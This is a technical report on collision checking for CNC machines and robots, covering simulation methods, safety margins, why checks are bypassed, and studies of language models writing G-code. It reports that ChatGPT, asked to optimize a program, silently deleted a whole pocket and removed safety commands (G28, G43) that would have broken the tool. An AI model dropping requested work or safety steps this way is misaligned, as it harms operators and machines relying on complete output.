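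### Collisions between two tests

The simplest way to check a moving tool for collisions is to stop the simulation at regular intervals and test whether anything overlaps. According to MachineWorks, most products worked this way around 2000 and could miss thin objects and glancing contacts between tests.

Suppose a tool 3 mm in diameter moves at 500 mm per second and the software tests for collisions every 20 milliseconds, so the tool advances 10 mm between tests. If its path runs through the center of a round pin 5 mm in diameter, the two overlap while their centers are less than 4 mm apart, which is the sum of their radii. The overlap therefore lasts for 8 mm of travel. Two consecutive tests can fall on either side of it, and with random timing the software misses the collision this way one time in five.

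For a path that passes 3 mm to the side of the pin's center, the overlap lasts for

2 × √(4² − 3²) ≈ 5.3 mm,

and the check misses the collision 47 percent of the time. Testing every 15 milliseconds would catch every head-on collision. But however short the interval is, some glancing contact is shorter.

The sampling rate also affects simulated material removal. Chakal and colleagues monitored a mill that can move at 10 meters per minute. At that speed, it travels 83 mm between readings if the software reads its position twice a second, and about 8 mm at 20 readings a second. The team switched from two readings a second to 20 because the model was removing the wrong material.

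A continuous check tests the whole swept volume. For the round tool and pin, the software needs only one calculation, which finds the shortest distance from the pin's center to the line the tool's center follows. If that distance is less than 4 mm, the tool and pin collide.

Collision detection becomes harder when both bodies move. Their swept volumes may overlap even though one body leaves the shared space before the other arrives, so the software also has to compare their timing. If both move in straight lines at constant speed, it can subtract the first body's velocity from the second's, treat the first as stationary and sweep only the second.

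Rotations usually require an approximation. When a rotary table turns by 1°, a point 500 mm from the axis moves 8.7 mm, so testing only the two end positions leaves a large gap untested. Sweeping along a straight line between them follows the true arc to within 0.02 mm, an error that a safety margin can cover.

### Enlarging the tool by a safety margin

Suppose the real tool is never more than a distance e from its simulated position. If the real tool hits a clamp, the simulated tool must come within e of the clamp. A simulated tool enlarged by e on every side will therefore hit the clamp too, and the check will reject the program.

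When there are several errors, the margin has to cover their sum. If the clamp may be 1 mm out of place, the tool's measured size may be wrong by 0.3 mm, and the machine may stray 0.2 mm from its path, a margin of 1.5 mm is enough.

A margin around the tool can also keep a sampled check from missing collisions. With tests 10 mm apart on a straight path, the tool is never more than 5 mm from a tested position, so a 5 mm margin covers the positions in between. But it also makes the 3 mm tool 13 mm wide in the check. If the program sends the tool midway between two clamps that are 10 mm apart, the check rejects the program because the enlarged tool doesn't fit, even though the real tool has 3.5 mm to spare on each side.

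Testing every 2 milliseconds takes ten times as many tests, but it reduces the necessary margin to 0.5 mm and the enlarged tool to 4 mm, which fits easily. A continuous check needs no margin for sampling, so the whole margin can cover physical errors.

Large margins are often impractical in machining because tools routinely work close to a vise. With a margin of 1.5 mm, the check rejects any move within 1.5 mm of a jaw, even an intended one. The programmer can move the clamp, raise the part or override the alarm, but someone who overrides alarms every day may eventually override a real one. It makes sense to give the holder and spindle a larger margin than the tool, and the cutting edges no margin against the stock they are meant to cut.

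Margins work only for errors with a known limit. If the operator enters an offset that puts the tool an inch too low, only a margin of about 25 mm would cover it, and a check with that margin would reject most useful programs. If the model leaves out a clamp, no reasonable margin will help.

### What carries over to robot arms

A robot arm is also a chain of solid bodies, so the same geometry applies. *Swept Volumes*, by Abdel-Malek, Blackmore and Joy, reviews methods for calculating the space that robot links sweep, and CoEx, a system that checks robot programs, uses a swept-volume test. Just as a CNC simulator updates the stock, robot software has to update its model when the gripper picks up a box, removing the box from the surroundings and adding it to the arm.

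A robot's elbow and forearm can hit things even when the gripper's path is clear, so the simulator needs to check every link. Sampling is also more likely to miss a collision, because a joint turning at 90° per second moves a point one meter away by 31 mm in 20 milliseconds. The position error caused by a small error in a joint angle also grows with distance from the joint. An error of 0.1° at the shoulder shifts a point one meter away by 1.7 mm, so an outstretched arm needs a larger margin than a folded one.

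Two arms that share a workspace raise the same timing problem as two tools on one machine. If their timing is reliable, the software can compare their positions at each moment. If one arm may have to wait for a sensor or a person, it is safer to require that their complete swept volumes do not overlap. This works however long the delay, but it also prevents the arms from taking turns in the same space.

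Swept volumes are harder to compute for objects that bend. Abdel-Malek and colleagues describe swept-volume equations with an added term for a body that changes shape, and researchers have used them for cutting tools that bend under load. Someone has to supply that term, which for a cable hanging from a robot's wrist depends on the cable's weight and stiffness and on how the arm has just moved. The software could instead treat everything within the cable's reach as solid, but with 300 mm of loose cable, that would add a ball 600 mm wide to the wrist and rule out most work near other objects.

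Most robot tasks do not produce a shape, so a check can rarely compare the result with a design, as it can in machining. A program that puts a vial in a rack has a target position, and a check can test whether the vial ends up there.

The largest difference between checking a machine tool and checking a robot is how completely the surroundings can be modeled in advance. Nearly everything inside a machine tool has a model before the program starts, and the stock normally changes shape only where the program cuts it. A robot often has to rely on cameras, which show the front of a box but not what is behind it. Software that treats the hidden space as solid rejects many safe motions, but if it treats the space as empty, it may accept a motion that causes a collision. People and objects can also move after the camera records them. If a hand moves at one meter per second, a check based on a half-second-old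 image would need a margin of half a meter around it.

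## Why a program that passed simulation can still fail on the machine

A machine may still crash or cut a bad part even if the simulator interprets the G-code exactly as the controller does and finds every overlap between two bodies. This can happen because the setup on the machine differs from the setup in the model, or because cutting involves forces, vibration and heat, which a purely geometric model leaves out. Robotics researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between a simulation's predictions and the real system's behavior.

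Setup errors are usually more dangerous than bending or heat, because they can put a tool millimeters or even centimeters out of position. Bending and heat typically shift a surface by hundredths of a millimeter, which can ruin a part but rarely damages the machine.

### What causes crashes and what they cost

*Avoidance of collision-caused spindle damages* (Abele and Korff, 2011) gives the most frequent causes of collisions as programming errors and operator mistakes, such as positioning the workpiece wrongly or choosing the wrong tool. ETMM's *Radar-based collision protection moves closer to the shop floor* also lists operating error among the main causes of breakdowns. A simulation in the programming office can find programming errors, but it can't detect that the operator will later clamp the workpiece in the wrong place.

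The spindle is one of the parts most likely to be damaged in a collision. *Spindle Crash* (Maier and Kimmelmann, 2017) cites surveys that attribute between 35 and 60 percent of spindle failures to collisions. It also cites a study that attributes 85 percent of spindle failures to damaged bearings and 40 percent of the bearing damage to collisions, so collisions that damaged bearings would account for 34 percent of all failures. These figures are shares of spindle failures, so they don't show how often programs cause collisions, let alone programs that passed simulation.

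Abele and Korff put the cost of repairing or replacing a damaged spindle at up to €20,000. A machine-tool laboratory in Aachen estimates that replacing the damaged components costs $25,000 on average, according to *How to minimize spindle crash damage* in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. An engineer whose company sells crash protection says replacing the whole spindle can cost more than $45,000.

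Maier and Kimmelmann staged a crash at the University of Stuttgart by dropping a 90 kg weight onto a steel bar held in a spindle turning at 6,000 revolutions per minute. The weight struck at about 2.7 meters per second, faster than the 2 meters per second that Abele and Korff give for the fastest rapid moves. The contact lasted about 7 milliseconds, produced a force of 48,000 newtons and broke the bar.

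The spindle's manufacturer then dismantled the bearings, and Maier and Kimmelmann measured the rings and found grooves about 2 thousandths of a millimeter deep. The grooves were 17.1° apart, the same spacing as the bearing's 21 balls, which had dented the rings on impact. Even these shallow dents made the spindle vibrate noticeably more. A machine that still runs after a crash may therefore have a damaged spindle that can fail hours later.

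### A tool 12 mm longer than its record

Suppose the controller's tool table gives a tool's length as 100 mm, but the operator has loaded one that is 112 mm long. The program moves the tool over a clamp with a planned gap of 10 mm. The controller sets the spindle height for a 100 mm tool, so the actual gap is

10 − (112 − 100) = −2 mm.

The tool hits the top 2 mm of the clamp, probably at rapid speed. A simulation with the same tool table shows a 10 mm gap, which satisfies a 3 mm safety margin.

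The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. Suppose the operator correctly measures a tool as 100 mm long, but the programmer modeled it as 112 mm. The tip is at the right height, but the holder is 12 mm lower than in the simulation. If the programmer planned for the holder to pass 10 mm above a clamp, it hits the clamp. The simulation therefore needs to match both the controller's tool table and the tool actually in the holder.

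A clamp in the wrong place, an oversized block of stock or an outdated program on the controller can cause a false pass, in which the check accepts a harmful program. An operator can also cause a crash by pressing the wrong button while moving an axis manually.

Even a simulation on the machine's own controller may not match the run that follows. The *TNC7 User's Manual for Setup and Program Run* (2024), from the German controller maker HEIDENHAIN, lists the settings that have to be the same in both, including the workpiece's zero point and rotation, the offset of each axis and the model of how the axes move. The simulated tool-change position may still differ from the real one, and the simulation doesn't show movements that the PLC commands. HEIDENHAIN recommends checking for collisions in the simulation only as a supplement to checking for them during the run.

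### Measuring the setup with a probe

The most direct remedy for a wrong offset is to measure it on the machine. The spindle holds a touch probe, which has a small ball on the end of a thin stylus. The controller stores the position where the ball touches the workpiece, so the operator doesn't have to type it. Many machines can also measure a tool's length, radius and wear. In the example, measuring the tool would put 112 mm in the tool table, and the controller would then raise the spindle by 12 mm to restore the planned gap.

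A probe can crash too, because the machine needs to know roughly where the workpiece is before the probe can find it exactly. *Concept for collision avoidance in machine tools based on geometric simulation*, by Barton, Männle and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the simulation company ModuleWorks, discusses this problem. Someone has to enter that rough position by hand or take it from the CAM project. Collision monitoring also gives less protection at this stage. HEIDENHAIN's system stops monitoring the stylus and ball during a probing cycle, because it would otherwise prevent the contact the probe needs to make.

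Probing also measures only the points the probe touches. A few points on the stock can show where it sits but won't reveal a forgotten clamp on the other side.

The simulation needs the measured tool dimensions and offsets. Protect MyMachine/3D Twin, a Siemens product described in Industry Insider's *Comprehensive real-time protection for CNC machine tools thanks to a digital twin* (2026), reads them directly from the controller. If a probe changes the active offset, the simulation updates immediately. Reading the values directly prevents copying errors between computers, but it doesn't correct a wrong value in the controller. If the tool table lists a 112 mm tool as 100 mm, the simulation will also use 100 mm.

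### Collision checks that run ahead of the machine

The operator often finishes the setup just before cutting begins. Several manufacturers therefore run a second collision check on the machine during the job, slightly ahead of the actual motion.

ModuleWorks began developing a collision-checking system for a European machine builder around 2015, according to *Eliminating all CNC Machine Crashes by 2030* (Murtezaoglu, 2025). The controller provides the positions of the machine's components about one second before they reach them. A separate industrial computer uses these positions to simulate the coming motion and metal removal, and stops the machine if it finds a collision. Okuma, a Japanese machine builder, runs its virtual machine "seconds ahead of the actual one," according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Technology Targets Crashes*.

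These systems differ in what they protect. HEIDENHAIN's covers the machine, the tools and any fixtures that the user has modeled, but does not automatically check for collisions with the workpiece. The ModuleWorks and Siemens 3D Twin systems also update the shape of the stock as the tool cuts it.

Checks on the machine can also cover manual movements, which no simulation of the program can. Barton and colleagues explain that the ModuleWorks system slows a manually controlled axis as it approaches an obstacle and stops it before contact. After a collision warning, HEIDENHAIN's controller allows only manual moves that increase the distance between the two objects.

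Siemens' *SINUMERIK ONE Monitoring and compensating* (2023) describes several limits of the controller's built-in collision avoidance. The function calculates the distance between modeled bodies and stops the axes if a planned move would bring two of them too close together. It cannot monitor unmodeled bodies. If an operator loads a tool through certain menus, the model may keep the old tool until someone requests an update. When the calculation takes too long, the controller raises an alarm that the collision check is incomplete, but the machine builder can suppress that alarm.

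The preview also depends on knowing the motion in advance. A PLC can start an axis without warning, and the axis may collide with something almost immediately. In that case, the controller can detect the danger only from the current commanded position. It then makes an emergency stop, which Siemens cautions may come too late.

An AI agent that continually adjusts the speed or target of an axis could cause the same problem, because the controller may have no reliable preview of the motion.

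Another obstacle is the work of modeling each setup. An Okuma specialist told Cutting Tool Engineering that collision avoidance works best for long production runs, because the user sets it up once for thousands of parts. Some shops that constantly change jobs, where setup mistakes are most likely, don't use it because the setup takes too long.

ModuleWorks has published a free data format for transferring models of tools, holders and clamps from CAM software to the machine. This saves work and prevents some mistakes, but the file describes the planned setup, so someone still has to check that what the operator built matches the plan.

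### How far a machine travels before it stops

A machine needs time to react and distance to brake. If it travels at speed v, reacts after time t and slows down at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 1 meter per second, with a delay of 20 milliseconds and braking at 10 m/s²,

d = 1 × 0.02 + 1²/(2 × 10) = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 m.

At 1 meter per second, a realistic rapid traverse speed, the machine takes 120 milliseconds to stop and travels 70 mm in that time. Abele and Korff report that some machines move twice as fast. At 2 meters per second, with the same delay and braking, the machine would travel 240 mm before stopping.

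A system that doesn't react until the tool is 3 mm from a clamp can prevent a collision only if the tool is moving slower than about 0.12 meters per second. At rapid speed, it has to detect the problem much earlier. In this example, a one-second preview gives more than enough warning, even after allowing time for the calculation.

Siemens sets its standard preview at 100 controller cycles, which is 0.2 seconds if a cycle takes 2 milliseconds. It recommends 200 cycles for machines that brake slowly and 300 if emergency stops still occur.

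Real machines also can't apply full braking instantly. Suppose the braking in the example takes 50 milliseconds to build up and another 50 to ease off. The braking distance then rises from 50 to 75 mm, and the total rises to 95 mm. *A Real-time Collision Prevention System for Machine Tools (part II)* (2016) includes this effect in its calculation and shows when it matters.

Force sensors react too late to prevent contact. Modern Machine Shop's *Monitoring Devices Head Off Disaster* describes a system that shuts down a machine 2 to 3 milliseconds after the force exceeds a limit. Stopping from 1 meter per second in 3 milliseconds would require braking at more than 300 m/s², over thirty times the rate in the example, so an axis at rapid speed will keep moving well after the shutdown signal. The sensor can still reduce the damage, and Modern Machine Shop compares it to an airbag.

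Another approach surrounds each moving part with a virtual hull as large as its stopping distance. *A Real-time Collision Prevention System for Machine Tools* (2013) describes a system that calculates each hull from the part's maximum speed and braking rate. The system intervenes when hulls meet, so it doesn't need to know the planned path.

A hull large enough for rapid moves is far too large for cutting. At a cutting speed of 1 meter per minute, the stopping distance in the example is 0.35 mm. A fixed 70 mm hull is 200 times as large as necessary and would stop the machine during ordinary work near a clamp. The 2016 paper reports that unnecessary or early stops increased downtime in industrial use. It proposes adding another hull and letting users set target speeds, so that the machine can slow down before it has to stop.

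### False alarms and the off switch

An unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds, and if the tool stops in the middle of a cut, it can also leave a mark on the part. Murtezaoglu warns that operators may turn off a system that stops the machine too often, and a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology told Cutting Tool Engineering that users of one system had already done so.

Murtezaoglu writes that his company's system now avoids collisions without false alarms if the user enters the tools and clamps exactly. He gives no test data, and most users will sometimes enter something wrong.

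Because real collisions are rare, even a fairly accurate system may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one job in a thousand would end in a collision. A system that catches every collision but also stops 1 percent of harmless jobs will stop about 11 jobs in a thousand, 10 of them harmless. After a few months, an operator has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

A survey for Germany's accident insurers, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), gives some evidence of how often people bypass other protective devices. On average, its 940 respondents, most of them workplace-safety specialists, estimated that 37 percent of protective devices on machines were bypassed at least temporarily. They also thought about a third of companies tolerated this. Of the reasons they gave, 43 percent concerned saving time or increasing output.

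The survey covered devices such as guards and door switches, and its figures are estimates, but the motives probably apply to collision software too. Apfeld and colleagues also examined 202 cases of tampering in factories. Most of the machines were machining centers, presses, and CNC mills and lathes. The problem was not limited to old equipment, since 58 percent of all the machines dated from 1995 or later.

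Operators sometimes have to turn collision avoidance off, so manufacturers can't simply remove the option. If two parts of a machine end up too close together, Siemens tells the operator to deactivate collision avoidance before moving them apart, but it lets the machine builder restrict who can do this. HEIDENHAIN's controller shows an icon while monitoring is off. The company tells users to test the program one line at a time during a temporary deactivation and to turn monitoring back on immediately afterward.

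### Matching camera images to the model

Collision avoidance can stop the machine in time only if its model matches the real setup. Barton and colleagues proposed using a camera to check the match automatically. The simulation produces an image of the workpiece and clamps as they should appear, and other software compares it with a photograph from inside the machine.

The comparison uses outlines because the simulated image doesn't look realistic. Metal chips, coolant and reflections make the outlines difficult to find by adding edges that are not in the model. The team photographed the scene under two lights in turn and deleted any edge that moved when the light changed. They identified coolant by its color and removed the edges within it. A third filter kept the main straight lines and suppressed the small, randomly oriented edges of chips and scratches.

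The Karlsruhe team later built a complete version on the same type of machining center. A neural network first finds the workpiece and clamps in the photograph. The software then slides the simulated outline across the photographed one and calculates the match at each position:

match = overlapping outline pixels / all pixels in the simulated outline.

The position with the highest score gives the most likely offset in the image. To convert it to millimeters, the software moves the simulated object a known distance along each axis and measures how far its image moves. It then corrects the model and repeats the comparison until the two agree. If it can't find a good match, it keeps the machine from starting.

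After a successful match, the software calculates a new toolpath for the workpiece's actual position and sends the new G-code to the controller. The operator still has to start the program. Because this program is not the one the programmer simulated, the collision check during machining becomes especially important.

The team tested the system on 16 workpieces with deliberate position errors of 20 to 100 mm. The target was to reduce each error to less than 3 mm, a typical clearance in collision avoidance. After correction, the measured errors on the parts cut with three axes ranged from −0.95 to 2.375 mm in X and from −2.35 to 2.55 mm in Y.

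The system met its target on each axis, but if the two largest errors occurred together, the workpiece would be about 3.5 mm out of place, which is more than the clearance. The errors also weren't centered on zero. The team attributed this mainly to calibration, so better calibration might reduce them.

The camera can locate the workpiece to within a few millimeters. That is accurate enough to keep a probe from crashing, but not to cut a precise part. The probe can then measure the workpiece accurately.

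With only one camera, the software must also assume that the workpiece has moved within a known plane, such as the table surface. If the workpiece sits too high, the result could be wrong. The comparison covers only the workpiece and clamps, so it would not detect the 112 mm tool in the earlier example.

The camera keeps checking during machining, but each image takes 1.8 seconds to process, and a tool at rapid speed could travel 1.8 meters in that time. The team considers the check too slow for a safety function, although it can detect a workpiece that has come loose.

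### Forces that bend the tool

Even with a perfect setup, the cutting force pushes the tool away from its programmed path. For a round tool held at one end, engineers can estimate the movement of the tip with the formula for a bending beam:

δ = FL³/(3EI), where I = πd⁴/64.

F is the sideways force, L the length of tool that sticks out, E the stiffness of the material and d the diameter. Take a carbide tool 10 mm in diameter that sticks out 50 mm, with a force of 300 newtons at the tip. Carbide has an E of about 600 gigapascals, or 600,000 newtons per square millimeter. Then I is about 491 mm⁴ and

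δ = 300 × 50³/(3 × 600,000 × 491) ≈ 0.042 mm.

If the cutting force pushes the tool away from a wall, the wall will be about 0.04 mm too thick, but a geometric simulation will show it at the right size. The error is close to the 0.05 mm limit that Sullivan and colleagues found when they compared a simulated mask with a real one.

How far the tool bends depends strongly on its dimensions. If it sticks out 60 mm instead of 50, it bends by 0.073 mm. The grooves that carry chips away also make it less stiff. If they make it bend like a solid bar 8 mm in diameter, the deflection with 50 mm sticking out rises to about 0.10 mm. The holder and spindle also flex slightly.

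A force can also move the workpiece. Suppose a vise presses on it with 1,000 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.15. The two jaws together can resist a sideways force of

2 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 300 newtons,

so the cut in this example could pull the workpiece out of position. Most vises press much harder, but an operator may forget to tighten one properly. A geometric model treats the workpiece as fixed however loose the vise is.

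### Vibration

A tool that bends also springs back, and this vibration leaves small waves on the metal. When the next cutting edge reaches those waves, it cuts a chip of varying thickness, so the force varies too, which can make the vibration stronger. This self-reinforcing vibration, called chatter, leaves a rough surface and can break the tool.

Whether chatter starts depends on the depth of cut. For the simplest case, with one cutting edge and a tool that vibrates in only one direction, the greatest depth that is stable at every spindle speed is

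b = 2kζ(1 + ζ)/K.

Here k is the tool's stiffness, ζ describes how quickly vibration dies away, and K is the cutting force per square millimeter of chip cross-section. The tool in the bending example has a stiffness of 300/0.042, or about 7,100 newtons per millimeter. With a ζ of 0.03 and a K of 2,000 newtons per square millimeter, a plausible value for steel,

b ≈ 2 × 7,100 × 0.03 × 1.03/2,000 ≈ 0.22 mm.

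Milling cutters usually have several edges, and the direction of the force changes as the cutter turns, so the actual limit will differ. But the formula shows why a slender tool with little damping chatters easily.

Deeper cuts can be stable at certain spindle speeds, when successive edges strike in step with the tool's natural vibration. For a cutter with four edges that vibrates at 2,000 cycles per second, the best speeds are near 30,000, 15,000 and 10,000 revolutions per minute. Engineers plot the maximum stable depth against speed in a stability lobe diagram, which has a series of peaks.

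The calculation needs an accurate vibration frequency. If the tool actually vibrates at 1,900 cycles per second, the second of those speeds drops from 15,000 to 14,250. A program that runs at 15,000 might then chatter, even though the diagram shows a stable cut. An engineer can find the frequency by tapping the tool in the spindle with an instrumented hammer and measuring the tool's response. The result applies to that combination of tool, holder and spindle, and it may change if the tool sticks out further.

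### Heat, lag, wear and chips

Heat changes the size of both the machine and the part. If 500 mm of a steel drive screw warms by 10°C, it grows by about 0.06 mm, and a sensor that counts the screw's rotations won't detect this. A 200 mm aluminum part that is 20°C too warm during cutting will shrink by about 0.09 mm as it cools.

The axes also lag behind their commanded positions while they move. With a simple controller, the lag equals the speed divided by a setting called the gain. At 50 mm per second and a gain of 50 per second, the lag is 1 mm. On a straight path the tool merely arrives late, but on a circle it cuts inside the commanded path. For a circle with a radius of 20 mm, the radius comes out too small by about

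1²/(2 × 20) = 0.025 mm.

Many controllers reduce the lag by anticipating it. But Siemens' collision avoidance uses commanded positions rather than actual ones, so the company tells users to allow extra clearance for the difference.

Wear makes a tool smaller and usually increases the cutting force. The change in size is normally too small to affect a collision check, but it can matter for the part's accuracy. A cutter whose radius has worn down by 0.03 mm leaves that much extra metal on every wall it cuts.

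Chips can get under a workpiece while the operator clamps it. A chip 0.2 mm thick under one end tilts the workpiece, raising that end by 0.2 mm. During drilling, chips can also block a hole and break the drill.

A broken drill can lead to a larger crash. The simulation shows the hole as drilled even if the real drill has broken. If the next tool is a tap, which cuts threads inside the hole, the program will drive it into solid metal. A rapid move through a pocket can also hit metal that an earlier tool failed to clear.

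One way to detect such failures is to measure the spindle's power. HEIDENHAIN's controller can record it during a first cut and compare later cuts with that recording. If the power rises too far, the controller slows the feed, and it can stop the machine if slowing down isn't enough. It can also detect a worn or broken tool. The function is not intended for tools less than 5 mm in diameter, and the limit may be higher on a powerful spindle, where a small tool adds little to the total power.

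### Adding physics to the simulation

A physics-based machining model uses the geometry that an ordinary simulator already calculates to find how thick a chip each cutting edge removes. It estimates the cutting force by multiplying the chip's cross-section by a coefficient measured for the material. It can then use the force to predict how much the tool will bend, how much power the cut needs and whether the tool will chatter.

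A program whose path is free of collisions can still overload the spindle or snap a thin tool. A simulator can reject such a program if it calculates the power each cut needs. Suppose a cutter removes a strip of steel 10 mm wide and 2 mm deep at 1,000 mm per minute, or about 333 mm³ per second. If cutting takes 2 joules per cubic millimeter, the spindle needs to deliver about 670 watts. This check could be particularly useful for programs from a language model, which may choose a plausible path but an unsuitable speed or depth.

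The prediction is only as accurate as its inputs. If the estimated force is wrong by 20 percent, so is the predicted bending. In the earlier example, that is about 0.008 mm, small enough for the prediction to be useful. If the tool sticks out 52 mm instead of 50, the bending increases by 12 percent. A worn edge changes the force coefficient, so a value measured with a new tool becomes less reliable as the tool wears.

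Software companies have not fully combined these calculations with collision checking. In 2025 Murtezaoglu said that cutting physics would be part of his company's technology in the future. He expects that adding it will require cooperation among the makers of tools, controllers, machines and CAM software, because each has some of the necessary data.

### Which errors need measurement

A better model can correct an error that follows a known rule and has known inputs, but it can't detect that an operator has used the wrong clamp or that a drill has just broken.

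| Source of error | What a better model can do | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool length or work offset | Use the controller's values | The actual tool and workpiece |
| Misplaced or missing clamp | Check the corrected setup | The contents of the workspace |
| Lag behind commanded positions | Predict most of it | The response of the axes |
| Bending | Predict it and adjust the path | Cutting force and tool length |
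| Chatter | Suggest a stable speed and depth | Vibration of the tool in its spindle |
| Heat | Correct for expected growth | Temperatures or changes in position |
| Wear, breakage and chips | Estimate gradual wear | The tool and the cut during the job |

Some of these measurements stay accurate longer than others. An axis may respond in much the same way for months, but a tool's length needs checking whenever someone changes the tool. A measurement of the spindle's power may be out of date within seconds.

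The same applies if an AI system writes the program. A language model that receives an incorrect tool length of 100 mm will use it, as a CAM system would, and repeating the simulation with that value won't reveal the mistake. An AI agent with access to a probe could measure the setup itself. But if it can also change the offsets, the controller needs to prevent it from doing so after the simulation.

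If the assumed tool lengths, offsets and clamp positions are stored with the approved program, the controller can compare them with new measurements before the first move and block the program if they differ too much. With a tolerance of 0.5 mm on tool length, this check would reject the 112 mm tool. The same method could check the position of a robot's workpiece, but it would not catch errors unrelated to position. For example, a laboratory pipetting machine can make every planned movement correctly and still draw up the wrong volume of a thick liquid.

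## Language models that write machine-tool programs

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write G-code the way it writes any other text, without first calculating a toolpath from a model of the part, as CAM software does. A wrong coordinate therefore looks as plausible as a right one, so most projects in this field add some kind of check.

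Usually, the model writes a program, other software tests it, and any error message goes back to the model along with the faulty program. The model rewrites the program and the software tests it again, until it passes or the allowed attempts run out. A machinist who simulates a program, sees a collision and edits a line does much the same. But the machinist can notice anything odd on the screen, while the model receives only the errors that the software can detect.

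### A loop that checks the path from above

*GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes an early loop of this kind for machining. The user types a description of the job, and a language model extracts the dimensions, path, depth, speeds and other values. Software compares them with a list of required values, asks the user for any that are missing, and draws the path in two dimensions for the user to confirm. If the job contains several shapes, the system writes code for each one and then combines the code.

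The draft program has to pass these checks:

- Every code must appear on a list of known codes, so `G022` typed for `G02` fails.
- No command may follow `M30`, which ends the program.
- The tool may not make a rapid move while cutting. The software infers that it is cutting from the commands that start the spindle and the feed.
- During drilling, the tool may not move sideways below a set height.
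- The path must match the one that the user confirmed.

The last check uses the Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of points are. For a programmed path A and a confirmed path B, it is the larger of

max over a in A (distance from a to the nearest point of B), and
max over b in B (distance from b to the nearest point of A).

Suppose the user wants a square with 50 mm sides, but the program puts one corner at (50, 55) instead of (50, 50). If this 5 mm distance exceeds the tolerance, the software adds it to the next prompt and the model tries again.

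The published algorithm reads only the X and Y coordinates, so a program that cuts the same square 10 mm deep instead of 1 mm still gets a perfect score of zero. If the software compares only the corner points, a program that visits the four corners in the wrong order and cuts diagonally across the middle also scores zero.

The loop automates the backplot, but none of its checks uses a model of the stock or the clamps. The user can load the finished program into CAMotics, a free simulator that removes virtual metal, but has to do so by hand, and the result doesn't go back to the language model.

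Abdelaal and colleagues tested four models: GPT-3.5, CodeLlama, Zephyr, and a small StarCoder model they had trained further on G-code. All four date from 2022 or 2023 and are several generations old. The six jobs were a square, a hexagon, an irregular outline, a circle, a rectangular pocket with two round islands, and a grid of holes. The team ran each test five times.

When the models worked directly from the user's description, the best two succeeded about 80 percent of the time. When the system first sorted the description into the list of required values, CodeLlama and StarCoder succeeded every time. Adding passages from CNC manuals to the unsorted descriptions made all four models worse. The circle and the pocket needed the most rewrites.

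Success here means passing the system's own checks, so a program that cut too deep or drove the tool through a clamp could still count as a success.

### Chatbots that write or alter whole programs

In *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025) used a commercial simulator, Siemens NX, to evaluate G-code written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (released in May 2024). They gave both models the same text describing the part, the tools and the machine. The part was a 150 mm cube with a stepped hole through the middle and a plain hole near each corner, and its top needed a 1 mm facing cut.

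GPT-3.5 could write working programs only for jobs that consisted entirely of drilling. It never produced a fully working program for a part with a central pocket. Its best attempt drove the tool into the workpiece, cut arcs in the wrong direction, left out some of the milling and put the pocket off center. GPT-4o's program produced the correct part in the simulator.

The team then planted three errors in a working program. They deleted the command that starts the spindle, replaced a cutting move with a rapid one, and changed the spindle speed from 7,160 to 716,000 revolutions per minute. GPT-3.5's answer was that the program had no errors, while GPT-4o found and corrected all three.

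Two of those errors don't change the tool's path. A simulator that only subtracts the swept volume removes virtual metal whether or not the spindle is turning, so it would still show a correct part. A language model that reads the program can therefore catch some mistakes that a geometric check misses. Three planted errors are too few to show how often the model would miss an error, and the study gives no success rate for writing programs. It covers only one simple part, and nobody machined that part to test the program.

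In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca used a working program from a CAM package to make three aluminum parts on a Haas mill. They then asked a late 2024 or early 2025 version of ChatGPT to rewrite the program for better quality, adding, "Please take into account to optimize cycle times as well." They set no limits on what ChatGPT could change.

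ChatGPT cut the time per part from 159 to 105 seconds, or 34 percent (the paper reports 37 percent), mainly by deleting the pocket, which had taken 45 seconds to machine. The remaining operations took 105 seconds instead of 114, a reduction of 8 percent.

ChatGPT also removed the `G28` commands, which send the machine back to a safe position, and `G43`, which applies the tool-length offset. The researchers had to restore `G43` before cutting anything. Without it, they write, the tool would have broken and the part would have been destroyed.

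On the surfaces that both programs cut, ChatGPT's version left an average roughness of 0.11 micrometers, compared with 0.68 for the original. The drawing allowed up to 3.2, so the original parts were already smooth enough. The improvement is hard to explain because ChatGPT raised the feed rates by 20 to 50 percent but the spindle speeds by only 8 to 17 percent, which normally makes a surface rougher. Each program made only three parts, so something other than the code may have caused the difference.

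The paper suggests that ChatGPT deleted the pocket because it tends to give short answers, and the pocket took up 31 percent of the code. That is possible, but one request about one program isn't enough to confirm it.

A collision check would have accepted the program without the pocket, because the tool never went where the pocket should have been and so couldn't hit anything there. Comparing the simulated part with the design would have revealed the leftover metal. CAM software calculates its paths from the design, so it is unlikely to leave out a whole feature unnoticed. A language model can leave one out unnoticed, so the comparison with the design is as important as the collision check. Finding the missing `G43` requires a simulator that applies the controller's actual tool offsets.

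### Comparing the program with the machine's display

A correct program can still be dangerous if the machine isn't ready for it. In *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025) tested whether a model that accepts images could check that the machine was ready. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, a short G-code program and a screenshot of a lathe's control screen.

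Three lights on the screen show whether the collet, the sleeve that grips the workpiece, is clamped and whether the X and Z axes have found their reference positions. Under the rules in the prompt, the spindle may start only when the collet is clamped, and an axis may move only after it has found its reference position. The model had to read the lights, check the code for errors, and decide whether the code was allowed in the machine's current state.

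The test used 16 pairs of programs and screenshots. In some runs, the prompt also included seven solved examples, and in some it included an extra image showing only the part of the screen with the lights. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 16:

| Question | Rules only | With examples | With examples and extra image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the collet clamped? | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Has X found its reference? | 10 | 12 | 15 |
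| Has Z found its reference? | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Is the code valid? | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Do the code and display agree? | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The examples helped with most questions but made the answers about the collet much worse. On those, the model scored below chance with examples alone and only matched chance with the extra image. The collet light is also the most dangerous one to misread, because a lathe that starts with an open collet can throw the workpiece.

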